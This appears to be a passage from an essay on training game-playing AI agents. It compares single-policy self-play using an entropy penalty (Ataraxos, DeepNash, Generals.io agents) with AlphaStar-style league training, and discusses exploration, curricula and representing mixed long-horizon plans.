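The convergence proofs cover two-player zero-sum games, but the method can work in other games. Versions of Ataraxos beat the best earlier programs at dou dizhu, a card game in which one player faces two, and set records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The dou dizhu result measures strength against particular programs. In Hanabi, the agents played with copies of themselves, so their scores don't show how well they would cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

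The proofs also assume that the agent knows how good every action is. In the rock-paper-scissors calculation, each update uses the exact earnings of all three moves. An agent in a large game has to estimate these values from the games it plays, and it can't learn the value of a position it never reaches. The penalty against certainty helps because it keeps the agent trying unusual actions. On a nine-cell board, this gives the agent a good chance of trying most lines of play.

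Self-play with a single policy wasn't enough at the start, even in Generals.io. A random policy hardly ever captured an enemy base 17 or more steps away, so Straka and colleagues began training with the bases two to six steps apart and widened the gap in stages. The agent needed these easier games, but it didn't need a population of other agents.

Finally, the network must be able to represent the equilibrium. DeepNash's network gave every legal move some probability, even blunders, so the team added steps to remove very unlikely moves. A mixture of long plans is harder to represent because later choices have to fit earlier ones. Suppose an agent should prepare an air attack in half its games and a ground attack in the other half, and each attack needs two matching buildings. If the network picks each building at random, independently of the other, half its games end up with one building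 for each attack. Ataraxos avoids this problem when setting up its pieces because its network chooses each placement based on the pieces already placed.

Even if the network can represent the equilibrium, penalising the policy for certainty may not correct misjudgments like KataGo's, which are unrelated to cycling between strategies.

### The objection from long games

Defenders of population training can reply that random actions rarely combine into a new plan. Suppose a plan in StarCraft needs 20 particular choices, and the penalty keeps the probability of each at 5%. The agent would complete the plan about once in 10^26 games, and Ataraxos trained on only 163 million games. The plan would therefore be missing from training even though the penalty keeps every action available.

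Generals.io weakens this objection, because its self-play games last about 730 turns and the agent still learned to play them well. But a long game does not necessarily require long plans. All armies in Generals.io consist of the same kind of unit, and capturing territory brings benefits within a few dozen turns. None of the games used to test these single-policy methods has a chain of buildings and units like the one that leads to Hydralisks in StarCraft.

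The same objection applies to a league if its exploiters explore only through random actions. Tencent's later league did better than Tencent's own copy of AlphaStar's league, but the later league's exploiters started from different human strategies, which may partly explain the advantage.

A single policy can also use such a source. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play, for example, is regularisation towards a human reference policy instead of a uniform one. In Generals.io, Straka and colleagues also tried hand-written strategies as references and found no improvement over the entropy bonus, but their agent could already discover good plans by itself.
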